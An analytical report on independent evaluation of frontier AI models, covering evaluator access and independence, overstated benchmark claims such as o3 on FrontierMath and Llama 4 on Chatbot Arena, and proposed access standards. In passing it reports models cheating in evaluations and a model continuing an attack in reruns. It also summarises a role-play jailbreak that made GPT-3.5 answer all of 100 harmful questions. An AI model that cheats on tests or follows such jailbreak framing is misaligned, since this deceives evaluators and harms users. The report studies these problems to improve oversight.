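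These restrictions also affect what readers can conclude when nobody has published a way around a product's safeguards. The absence of a published workaround is some evidence that the safeguards are good, provided that many capable people were free to look for one and to report what they found. It is much weaker evidence if the company bans people who look. A safe harbour would help, but it wouldn't give anyone more than query access.

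### The dispute over British testing

Evaluators whom developers invite face a different problem, because developers can withdraw the invitation. The UK institute has relied on voluntary access since the government founded it in 2023. In September 2026, it lost some of that access for reasons that had little to do with its work.

In May, the US government announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and a spokesperson told Axios that it had also updated earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). In June, President Trump ordered a voluntary process in which companies would share models with the government 30 days before a broader release, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. The White House finished the framework in August but did not release the document or the measures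 that testers would use, Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

In early September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the UK institute first. The decision worried British officials, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) identifies the models as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which had gone on sale two days earlier.

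The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A model that is good at hacking may find flaws in government networks, and it makes sense to fix them before more people have the model.

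The time left for British tests depends on how long the American review takes. If American testers used all 30 days, or about 21 working days, and the company then launched on schedule, British testers would have no time before release. The two governments could avoid this by testing at the same time, but the White House would then have to trust the institute with an unreviewed model.

The Trump administration soon reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October summarised by Reuters in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its early access. He was "very confident" that it could test the latest models, but told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed" about whether any such outcome was permanent.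 Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026) quotes both remarks.

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued during the dispute that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* contrasts this with the institute's testing of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days before, and suggests that the next launch would show whether Anthropic's decision was a one-off. The institute has since tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, so access resumed for at least one important model, but Newton-Rex is still right that the institute had no power to require it.

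The lack of a British test is not evidence that a model is safe or dangerous. In September, the test was missing because of American policy, and readers could not have learned that from the institute's reports on other models.

### How true reports can mislead

Suppose ten evaluators test a model with a dangerous flaw. Each has a 70% chance of finding it, and none would report a flaw that isn't there. Seven find it, and the developer vetoes their reports. The other three publish honest accounts of careful tests that found nothing.

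Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance of such a flaw. If the reader believes these were the only three tests, the estimate should fall to about 3%, because three such evaluators would all miss a real flaw only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If the reader knew about the other seven, the estimate would rise to 100%. Every published sentence is true and each evaluator's claim is valid by itself, but the missing reports leave the reader with a false belief.

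The developer wouldn't need much luck to get three favourable reports on a flawed model. With ten evaluators working independently, a flawed model passes at least three of their evaluations 62% of the time. If readers knew that the developer always published exactly three favourable reports when it had them, those reports should lower their estimate of the probability that the model is flawed only from 50% to 38%.

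A company can get a similar effect without a veto by quoting favourable evaluators in its system card and leaving out the rest. Evaluators may also soften or abandon a report they expect the company to block. Readers can correct for selection only if they know how many evaluations started and what happened to each one. Anthropic set a good example when it included Apollo's inconclusive result in its Opus 4.6 system card. In a passage Apollo helped write, Anthropic told readers not to count the testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

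### Why developers review drafts

An evaluator that agrees to keep information confidential can learn things that a company would not tell the public. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under such an agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post. METR thought it very reasonable for a developer to check a draft for accidentally included trade secrets. Drafts may also contain working methods of defeating safeguards, which neither side should want to publish. A developer may also spot factual mistakes, such as a test run with the wrong settings.

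None of these reasons requires giving the developer the power to block conclusions. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company was checking only for confidential material, and METR says the review did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from sharing conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

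That warning was useful because readers couldn't have told from the finished post how OpenAI might have used its rights. If OpenAI had blocked a damaging conclusion, the post and its warning might never have been published. A contract can reduce this problem by letting the developer redact only agreed kinds of information, as METR's later arrangement with Anthropic does. METR's Frontier Risk Report also states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing else important to its conclusions. Such a statement helps readers judge a redacted report, but they won't see it if the report is never published.

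### Money and other ties

Testing is expensive, so more groups can take part if the developer pays for it. The terms of payment matter more than whether the developer pays. A fixed fee, paid before the results are known, gives the evaluator no direct reason to prefer a good result. A fee that depends on the launch going ahead does give the evaluator such a reason, and so does owning shares in the company, since a damaging report could reduce their value.

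An evaluator paid a fixed fee may still want to be hired again. METR has said it takes no funding from frontier developers, but it still needs their goodwill to get access to the next model.

Personal ties raise similar doubts. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR.

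AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at the leading companies are well suited to testing their models. That is a good reason to employ them, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. An evaluator can keep people with close ties to a company off tests of its models, and disclose any remaining ties.

Payment and personal ties matter most when readers can't see the evidence. If METR publishes transcripts that show a model cheating, readers can check them no matter who paid for the work. If most of the evidence is confidential, readers have good reason to ask who pays the evaluator's staff and who can end its access.

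## Cases in which published claims went beyond what was observed

In the best-documented cases since 2023, published claims went beyond what was observed because of ordinary choices about which questions to ask, which version to test and which conditions to mention. This can happen even when nobody has paid for a claim, blocked it or kept its evidence secret. These overstatements are poor evidence about anyone's motives, and several of the people involved corrected their own numbers.

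### A prime-number test with one right answer

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, July 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It reported that GPT-4 was "very good at identifying prime numbers" in March, with 97.6% accuracy, but "very poor on these same questions" in June, with 2.4%. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

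Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had lost mathematical ability. News coverage also misreported the test. Confino (2023), in *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple math problem…*, gave 97.6% and 2.4% as the model's success rates on a single question, whether 17077 is prime. In the study being covered, 17077 was only an example from a set of 500.

The team could query both versions through OpenAI's API, but Zou told Confino that these were "black-box models" and that the researchers didn't know how the network or its training data had changed.

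The reported 95-point fall in GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers, between its March and June versions, came from a test of 500 numbers. The main problem was that all of them were prime, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. Deeper access would not have fixed this. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor gave the same models 500 other numbers, each the product of two primes above 30 so that the models couldn't take shortcuts. The March version of GPT-4 almost always called these numbers prime too, and the June version almost always called them composite. A test with as many composites as primes would have put both versions near 50%, and the fall would have nearly disappeared.

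The March version's written reasoning had looked convincing, but the model had listed a number's possible divisors and then stated that none of them divided it, without doing any of the divisions.

The programming result had a similar weakness. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as submitted fell from 52% to 10%, and Chen and colleagues noticed that the June version had started adding formatting marks around its code. They didn't check whether the code was correct without the marks.

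Their evidence supports the narrower claim that, when asked whether a prime number was prime, the March version of GPT-4 usually said yes and the June version usually said no. This was still worth publishing because such a change can break software built on the model. It also supports their general conclusion that a service can change a great deal in three months under the same name. Zou said this was the paper's main message, and Zaharia confirmed that they were not suggesting OpenAI had made the model worse on purpose.

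Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the study contained no evidence that GPT-4 had lost ability, but that doesn't prove it hadn't. To find out, evaluators would have had to try much harder to get correct answers from the June version, using other prompts or fine-tuning.

### OpenAI's FrontierMath score for o3

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems written for Epoch AI, a research institute. In December 2024, OpenAI's Mark Chen said that the company's new model, o3, could score "over 25%" on it, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*. OpenAI had not yet released o3, and nobody outside the company had reproduced the score.

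OpenAI could observe everything it needed to make a claim about its own model, o3. It had the weights and chose the harness and the amount of compute. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and could see the solutions to all but a planned set of 50, which Epoch was still finishing. This doesn't mean that OpenAI trained o3 on the solutions, but outsiders had no way to check.

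*OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that the released o3 solved only about 10% of the problems in Epoch's own test, published on 18 April 2025. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing power or a different selection of problems, since an earlier version of the set had 180 problems and Epoch's had 290. If both selections were equally hard, chance would almost never produce the 15-point gap between Epoch's result and OpenAI's.

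ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) offers better evidence about the cause. ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, had also tested the December model, and OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model. OpenAI had tuned the released version for chat and product use and did not offer it with the same amount of computing power.

| Version of o3 | Setting | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
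|---|---|---|
| Preview, December 2024 | Low computing | 76% |
| Preview, December 2024 | High computing | 88% |
| Released, April 2025 | Low reasoning | 41% |
| Released, April 2025 | Medium reasoning | 53% |

The preview had another advantage on these puzzles, because OpenAI said that its training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset.

OpenAI's evidence therefore supported the claim that an internal version of o3, with a large computing budget, had solved over a quarter of the FrontierMath problems it tried, but not any forecast of how the version released to customers would perform. OpenAI's Wenda Zhou replied that the company had optimised the released model for speed and real-world use, and that this might lead to "disparities" with the December results. That explanation fits ARC Prize's findings, but it would have been more useful if OpenAI had published it with the original score.

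ARC Prize avoided a similar mistake in the same report. At the highest reasoning setting, the released o3 returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right, or about 30 puzzles. ARC Prize had noticed that models tended to finish easier puzzles first, so it left the 82% score off its leaderboard and warned readers not to rely on it. The model's score on the full set could have been from about 30% to 93%.

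### Errors in FrontierMath itself

Epoch later had to correct its own measurements. In June 2026, it corrected errors in 135 of the original 350 FrontierMath problems and removed another 12, for a total of 42%, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

Epoch describes the problems as "crafted and vetted by expert mathematicians", and it had reported scores as the share of problems a model solved. No developer had withheld anything relevant from Epoch. It had the questions, the recorded answers and the models' submissions, and was free to test any model and publish the results, but it lacked a reliable answer key. If every error had made the recorded answer wrong, someone who solved every problem correctly would have scored only 58% on the old version.

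Some of the errors may not have affected the answers, so their effect on any one score is hard to work out. In the worst case, if o3 was marked wrong on every faulty problem, Epoch's 10% on the whole set would be about 17% on the sound problems. The same adjustment would raise OpenAI's 25% to about 43%, so the errors don't explain the gap between the two results.

Epoch had observed only how often a model's answer matched the answer on file. It published the correction itself, gave the number of changes and kept the old version available, so others can work out which published scores they need to revise.

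### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena turns the votes into scores. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them.

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised the model's ratio of performance to cost, citing "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena" (quoted on programmer Simon Willison's blog). The score put Maverick ahead of GPT-4o and slightly behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

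Meta's sentence was accurate and disclosed that the score came from an experimental version. But it combined the score of a model people couldn't download with the price of the one they could. Meta knew the two models differed, but LMArena's voters saw only the answers of the model Meta had submitted.

LMArena then tested the released version, which ranked 32nd, as The Decoder reported. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that "Meta should have made it clearer" that it had customised the experimental model to appeal to human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could judge the answers themselves, and changed its policies.

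ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* reports that Meta denied any manipulation. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, who was leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun's account is evidence about intent, and Meta disputes it. Whoever is right, the supported claim is that a version of Maverick tuned for conversation, which Meta had not released, scored 1417.

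### Choosing the best of many private entries

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 unreleased Meta models in a sample of Arena contests from January to March 2025, all tested in the month before Llama 4 came out. It found another 16 on the Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Developers could test variants privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred.

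Each score is partly luck because it comes from a limited number of votes. A developer that enters several variants and reports the highest score tends to report the luckiest one. Suppose 27 identical models each get a score with a margin of error of about 20 points either way. On average, the highest score will be about 20 points above the models' true value.

In a test, Singh and colleagues submitted one model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two versions of a larger model. These had looked about equally good in the researchers' own tests, but they scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

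LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. It points out that the two identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error, so nobody should conclude that the copies differed. That is right, and it is also why choosing the higher score would mislead. LMArena's better argument is that the bias shrinks after release, as new visitors vote. If half of a model's votes are new, the 20 points of luck in the example fall to about 10. By LMArena's own analysis, the advantage after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes is about 11 points and approaches zero as votes accumulate.

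"The Leaderboard Illusion" went beyond its evidence when it estimated how much a company like Meta could gain by testing many private models on LMArena's leaderboard. The researchers could count Meta's private models but couldn't see their scores, so they estimated the benefit with a simulation. The paper's summary puts it at about 100 points for 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20. LMArena objected that the size of the benefit depends on how much the simulated models varied, which the researchers had chosen themselves. The simulation supports the claim that choosing the best of many entries raises the expected score, but it can't show how much Meta gained.

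The two sides also disagree about whether the practice was secret. Singh and colleagues call it an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena answers that it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as LMArena had room for. Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the critics work at Cohere, which enters its own models, and LMArena depends on its reputation for fairness. LMArena accepted part of the criticism. If a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, LMArena planned to mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

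### Changing scores at the launch of GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra with a page of benchmark results, then changed several of them. Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the page in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*.

| Score | First version | Later that day | 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, rate of hallucination (invented facts) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
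| GPT-5.6 Sol, rate of hallucination | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench (hacking) | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

OpenAI told Forlini that it had made the changes so that the numbers would be its "best estimate of available model performance". At least one number didn't fit that description, because the 11.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol came from a reasoning level that OpenAI did not sell. The company said it was looking into restoring the 5.5%. OpenAI had full access to its model and the test settings, so the only condition it failed to meet was that the setting match the product. The evidence supported the claim that Sol could score 11.5% at a level available only inside the company.

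That change is hard to explain as marketing. It doubled the score of the older model, which made Astra look like a smaller advance.

The changes in FrontierMath scores involve few problems, though they look large as percentages. Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, has 43 problems, and Epoch AI reports scores on the 41 it keeps private. Every percentage above corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 41. Astra's score of 97.6%, which OpenAI never changed, is 40 problems. Fable 5.1's score went from 36 problems to 32, then to 34.

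Those few problems affect how convincing Astra's lead is. By Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two success rates, two equally good models would differ by at least as much as 40 and 36 about one time in five, but by at least as much as 40 and 32 only about one time in 70. So for part of a day, OpenAI's page made a fairly weak comparison look strong.

OpenAI also reported 99.99% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a newer set of puzzles. ARC Prize tested Astra independently and measured 99.9% with an especially powerful harness and 63% with the standard one. Even 63% was higher than any other public model's score, which supports the claim that Astra was the best at these puzzles, but the claim that it had almost mastered them is true only with the more powerful harness.

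OpenAI replied that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the checkpoint, the harness and the run. Such variation could explain some of the smaller changes, but not a 37-point difference between two harnesses. The company warned on the page that its scores were "the maximum at any effort", and gave further conditions in footnotes.

### Safety tests run only with the safeguards on

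Readers may take a model to be harmless if its developer reports that it refused nearly every dangerous request. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) reviewed leading developers' safety disclosures and concluded that companies rarely evaluated their models both with and without safeguards, and that their published results were often too vague to inform policy.

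Testing a model with its safeguards on shows only what the safeguards let through, as in the earlier example of the chatbot that refused 95 of 100 questions. The 2023 ChatGPT study shows how far such a test can mislead. Chen and colleagues asked each model 100 sensitive questions that it was supposed to refuse, then asked them again inside a popular jailbreak, a story in which the chatbot plays an amoral character.

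| Model, March 2023 | Direct answers to plain questions | Direct answers with the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 21% | 78% |

A report based only on the plain questions would have ranked GPT-3.5 as the much safer model. Its safeguards blocked nearly all of those questions but failed every time against a jailbreak that was already on a public website. Jailbreaking is less thorough than removing the safeguards, and the study didn't measure whether the answers would help a criminal. The result still shows that a model that answers only 2% of plain questions may answer all of them when jailbroken.

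A developer could reply that customers only use the protected version, which is a good reply if the claim is about ordinary customers. "With its safeguards on, the model directly answered 2 of our 100 questions" is a valid claim, and readers can see that it doesn't cover stolen weights or skilled attackers.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a test without safeguards overstates what most users can get from the product. Bowen and colleagues warn that either result can mislead if a company reports it alone. Practice has since improved in some areas, as in the outside tests of GPT-5 later in 2025.

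### System cards that mention outside testing and little else

The least detailed version of this claim is a sentence in a system card stating that external experts tested the model before release. The developer knows who the experts were, how long they had to test, what access they were given and what they found. Readers don't, so they can't tell whether the experts spent a week prompting the model or two months fine-tuning it.

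Brundage and colleagues write that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of an evaluation or shows whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings. Without these details, a developer's published statement about an evaluation supports only the claim that some testing took place, and readers have only the developer's word for that.

Developers have a reason to withhold some of the details, which could help attackers or competitors. Brundage's team accepts that many of them are legitimately confidential, but a name, a number of days and a type of access seldom are. Anthropic's account of Apollo's inconclusive work on Opus 4.6 shows that a system card can be more informative.

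*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 published results, mostly ordinary benchmark scores, for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of these results, the report left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt or the limit on the answer's length. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders reported 16.6% of these settings and the developers reported none.

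For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually have nothing to compare it with. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half of cases.

The Astra system card shows why even small omissions matter. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the card gave barely any details of OpenAI's hallucination test, not even the number of questions. Without that number, readers can't tell whether the drop in the error rate from 4.2% to 2% was luck. With 240 questions, it would be a drop from ten mistakes to five, which could easily be luck. With 5,000, it would be a drop from 210 mistakes to 100, and something about the test or the model must have been different.

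### Four kinds of error

| Error | Cases | A question that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the wrong object | o3 on FrontierMath, Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench | Can customers use this version with these settings? |
| Inferring absence from too few tries | Anthropic's first account of its newest model's behaviour in the 2026 incidents | How often would this many tries have missed the problem? |
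| Taking behaviour for ability | GPT-4 on prime numbers, safety tests with safeguards on | What else could have produced these answers? |
| Reporting an attestation as a finding | System cards that mention unnamed outside testers | Who saw the evidence, apart from the developer? |

In a small case, Anthropic was somewhat reassured by a single run in which the model stopped its attack. In most of the later reruns, the model continued. Under the formula behind the 3/n rule, one successful run rules out only failure rates above 95%, at 95% confidence. The evidence in July supported the claim that the model had stopped once. Anthropic made the correction itself, using access that no outsider had.

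When people repeat a developer's own statement, they often present it as an established finding. For example, a developer writes that its search found no further incidents, and a news story reports that there were none. Holz complains that the most important findings about advanced AI are also the hardest to verify. People who repeat such a finding can at least attribute it to the company.

Two of the cases fit none of the four types. The error with the private entries on Chatbot Arena came from selection, since each score was real but only the best was published. FrontierMath had a faulty answer key. METR halved its estimate for GPT-5.4 because of a similar problem, as its software had also marked some answers wrongly, though in the model's favour.

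More access for the people making the claims would have prevented few of these errors. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic already had full access to their own models. Chen and colleagues needed to include composite numbers in their test, which anyone can generate, and Epoch needed to do more checking. Access would have made the most difference to the people reading the claims. With early access to the release version of o3 or Maverick, an outside evaluator could have published the lower score on launch day instead of days later.

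## Proposed standards for granting and reporting access

Many of the overstatements in the last section would have been easier to spot if each claim had come with a plain account of what its author could see. Some proposed standards specify what that account should contain, and others specify how much access developers should grant. An evaluator who has only an ordinary customer account can make a valid claim if they say so. Writing only "we had extensive access" tells readers very little, even if the evaluator held the weights for two months.

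Only the developer can meet a standard for granting access, but an evaluator can decide alone to report the conditions it worked under, unless it has signed a contract that forbids this.

### What the EU code asks of developers

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers both granting and reporting access. Independent experts wrote it to help companies comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission's AI Office could begin enforcing them a year later for new models and two years later for existing ones, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC).

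Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) promise to give evaluation teams "adequate access" to the model. This includes, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, raw output scores, reasoning traces and the version with the fewest safeguards. Teams should also get relevant information, such as the system prompt, training data and past test results, along with enough computing power and engineering help to find and fix faults in their tests. All of this applies to both independent outside evaluators and the company's own staff.

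The code gives 20 business days as an example of a period that suits most risks and methods. Charnock and colleagues slightly overstate this when they write that the code requires it. A company could argue that a familiar test needs less time, but it would need a good argument for allowing only three business days.

The words "as appropriate" leave room for disagreement, but another part of the code narrows it. Companies promise that their evaluations will match the efforts of whoever might misuse the model in the scenario under study. Criminals who stole the weights could fine-tune the model, so an evaluator studying that scenario needs to be able to fine-tune it too. Fine-tuning may be unnecessary for studying how a customer could misuse a chatbot. An evaluator who wants more access can therefore start by working out which tools the attacker would have.

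Companies can skip outside testing in two cases. The first is when they have looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. They must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed. To qualify, the new model must, among other things, score no higher than the older one on quick benchmarks. The company runs those benchmarks itself, so its own results can determine whether anyone else tests the model, though it must justify the exemption to the AI Office.

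In the version of the code on artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies also agree that after launch they will give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, and to the reasoning traces of both where available. They agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find. In return, the evaluators must follow rules such as not deliberately disrupting the service and not using their findings to threaten anyone. A company normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, except in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

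Evaluators get less privacy after a model launches. Companies no longer need permission to store and analyse evaluators' test data if they do so to assess and reduce serious risks, but they still need permission to train on it. Evaluators who plan to reuse their questions should therefore be more careful with them at this stage.

The code's reporting rules mostly serve the regulator. Each company must send the AI Office a report describing the access and other resources it gave to internal and outside evaluators, along with at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a model cheated in 10% of its runs, five random samples would contain no cheating 59% of the time, and five clean samples rule out only rates above about 45% with 95% confidence. The AI Office can ask for more, but the public gets at most a summary.

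Outsiders can still use the code to judge companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compared the outside testing of models from eight companies, three of them Chinese, with these provisions.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues tried to make the code's vague terms concrete. They surveyed public evaluation reports, earlier standards and research on open models, and in January 2026 proposed three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level below.

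| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries, checkpoints, a version without refusal training, raw reasoning traces, control over filters | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, choice of sampling method, token probabilities, the filters' verdicts | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines, the filters themselves |
| Training data | Excluded topics and sources, dual-use topics included, subjects of safety training | Nothing | Detailed contents and how staff selected them |
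| Product setup | System prompt, tools and permissions | Tool configurations, sampling settings | Design of the developer's harness |
| Developer's own tests | Statements about the results | Detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | List of measures, design and error rates of filters | Nothing | Filter thresholds, safety training data, rules on staff access |
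| Time | At least 20 business days | The same | More than 20 business days |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for the largest jumps or when the release decision depends on the results. They think AL2 is clearly feasible for companies today, because interfaces, secure enclaves and confidentiality agreements can address most of the remaining security risk.

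This scheme requires somebody to decide how big the jump is before the evaluators arrive. If a developer's own tests miss a new ability, the developer may class the release as a minor update and offer AL1. The evaluators then have fewer ways to find that ability. It would be safer to set the access level by how much harm a wrong answer could do, because people can estimate that without knowing the right answer.

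Charnock and colleagues match their access levels to three standards in the code, which they call "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. They put access to activations and gradients above the state of the art because, as of January, no outside evaluator had tried it on a closed model. That placement is debatable because the code's glossary defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology". Researchers had already used activations and unrestricted fine-tuning on open models to find abilities that prompting missed. If the forefront of research counts, companies can't keep a method out of the standard simply by never allowing it.

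### Levels of reliance on the company

Brundage and colleagues rank audits by how much the auditor has to trust the company. At the lower of their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole organisation, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions.

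AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and the proposal recommends it as a starting point for all models within about a year of the leading ones. AAL-2, a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, involves more non-public information and fewer unchecked statements. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. In January 2026, Brundage's team considered neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 technically or organisationally feasible, and recommended research and pilot projects to change that.

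These levels measure something different from access levels. Suppose a developer lets an evaluator read activations, compute gradients and fine-tune a model on the developer's servers for six weeks, which could meet most of AL3. But if the evaluator has only the developer's word that customers use this same model, it has not checked a central premise of its conclusion. Another evaluator might have only query access but have matched the servers' records against the release and interviewed the engineers. It would know less about the model's hidden abilities and more about whether its results apply to the product.

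The proposal also calls for auditors to attach conditions to their findings, which would lapse when a condition no longer held. This is sensible because products can change under the same name. An evaluator could write that a finding holds until the developer changes the weights, raises the default reasoning effort or gives the model new tools. The evaluator would then need a way to detect these changes, and the proposal recommends automated monitoring for fast-changing parts of a service.

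Miles Brundage, the lead author, used to work on policy at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, the institute that joined Apollo in calling for equal access. He told Fortune (*Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026) that companies were working out the norms for themselves and that "there's no one forcing them to work with third-party experts". His team therefore also recommends using government purchasing and insurance to give companies reasons to accept audits.

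The framework that Hurel and colleagues wrote for the Royal United Services Institute complements both sets of levels because it starts from the risks to the developer. An evaluator could use an access level to specify the access it needs, and this framework to agree with the developer on how to protect that access. The framework also distinguishes reading a model's internals from changing them, so a cautious developer can grant only part of AL3.

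### What a single label leaves out

A label such as "AL2" is quick to read but can hide large differences. Charnock and colleagues describe three degrees of access to the model and three degrees of disclosure for each of four kinds of information. That makes 243 possible combinations, even without counting how long access lasts, and only three of them have a label. The scheme lets companies offer different levels in different respects. For example, a company could grant weight-level access for a week and say almost nothing about its training data, and no label would describe that arrangement.

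The labels don't quite match their contents either. Charnock and colleagues say AL1 comes with "minimal information", but it includes the design and error rates of the developer's filters, which they elsewhere class as substantial disclosure. They also say AL1 gives evaluators too little time to rerun tests or design new ones, but its minimum of 20 business days is the same as AL2's.

The three levels omit some important conditions. Two evaluators could both report AL2 access even if one could send unlimited queries in private and publish anything, while the other had a daily query cap, a developer reading its prompts and a contract letting the developer block the report. A level is still a useful summary if it is reported with the full list.

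People also worry, with some justification, that levels built from current practice will make that practice look good enough. AL2 includes no more information about training data than AL1 because no leading company appeared to have disclosed more, so the standard now reflects companies' shared reluctance to disclose. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that they could see only public information about what companies had provided. Industry guidance from the Frontier Model Forum (2025) is even more cautious. It describes members' practices for outside assessments and recommends such assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the choice with the developer.

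However, a standard based on the best current practice would improve the typical evaluation. Brundage's team found that most outside assessments relied on public information and products anyone could use, so AAL-1 would be a big improvement for most of them. Even AL1 requires more time than the one-week windows in several published reports. The greater danger is that companies reach the lowest level and stop there. Both teams expect to revise their schemes as practice changes.

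### What evaluators promise under AEF-1

Under the AEF-1 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, members commit to asking for enough access and telling readers when they don't get it, since they can't guarantee access themselves. According to Charnock and colleagues, the standard calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". It recommends that evaluators see the system prompt, information about training, earlier internal results and known weaknesses where these matter to the test, and that they get fine-tuning access if customers have it.

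SecureBio, which helped to write AEF-1, has published an account of how it applies the standard. It tests a version of the model as close as possible to the one going on sale, with the same tools, reasoning settings and safeguards, and requests another version without filters or safety training. In its reports, SecureBio lists the configurations it had for each evaluation, the dates of access, the harness and the tools, and discloses any funding or the lack of it. It accepts payment to cover the cost of some assessments, but never payment that depends on the results.

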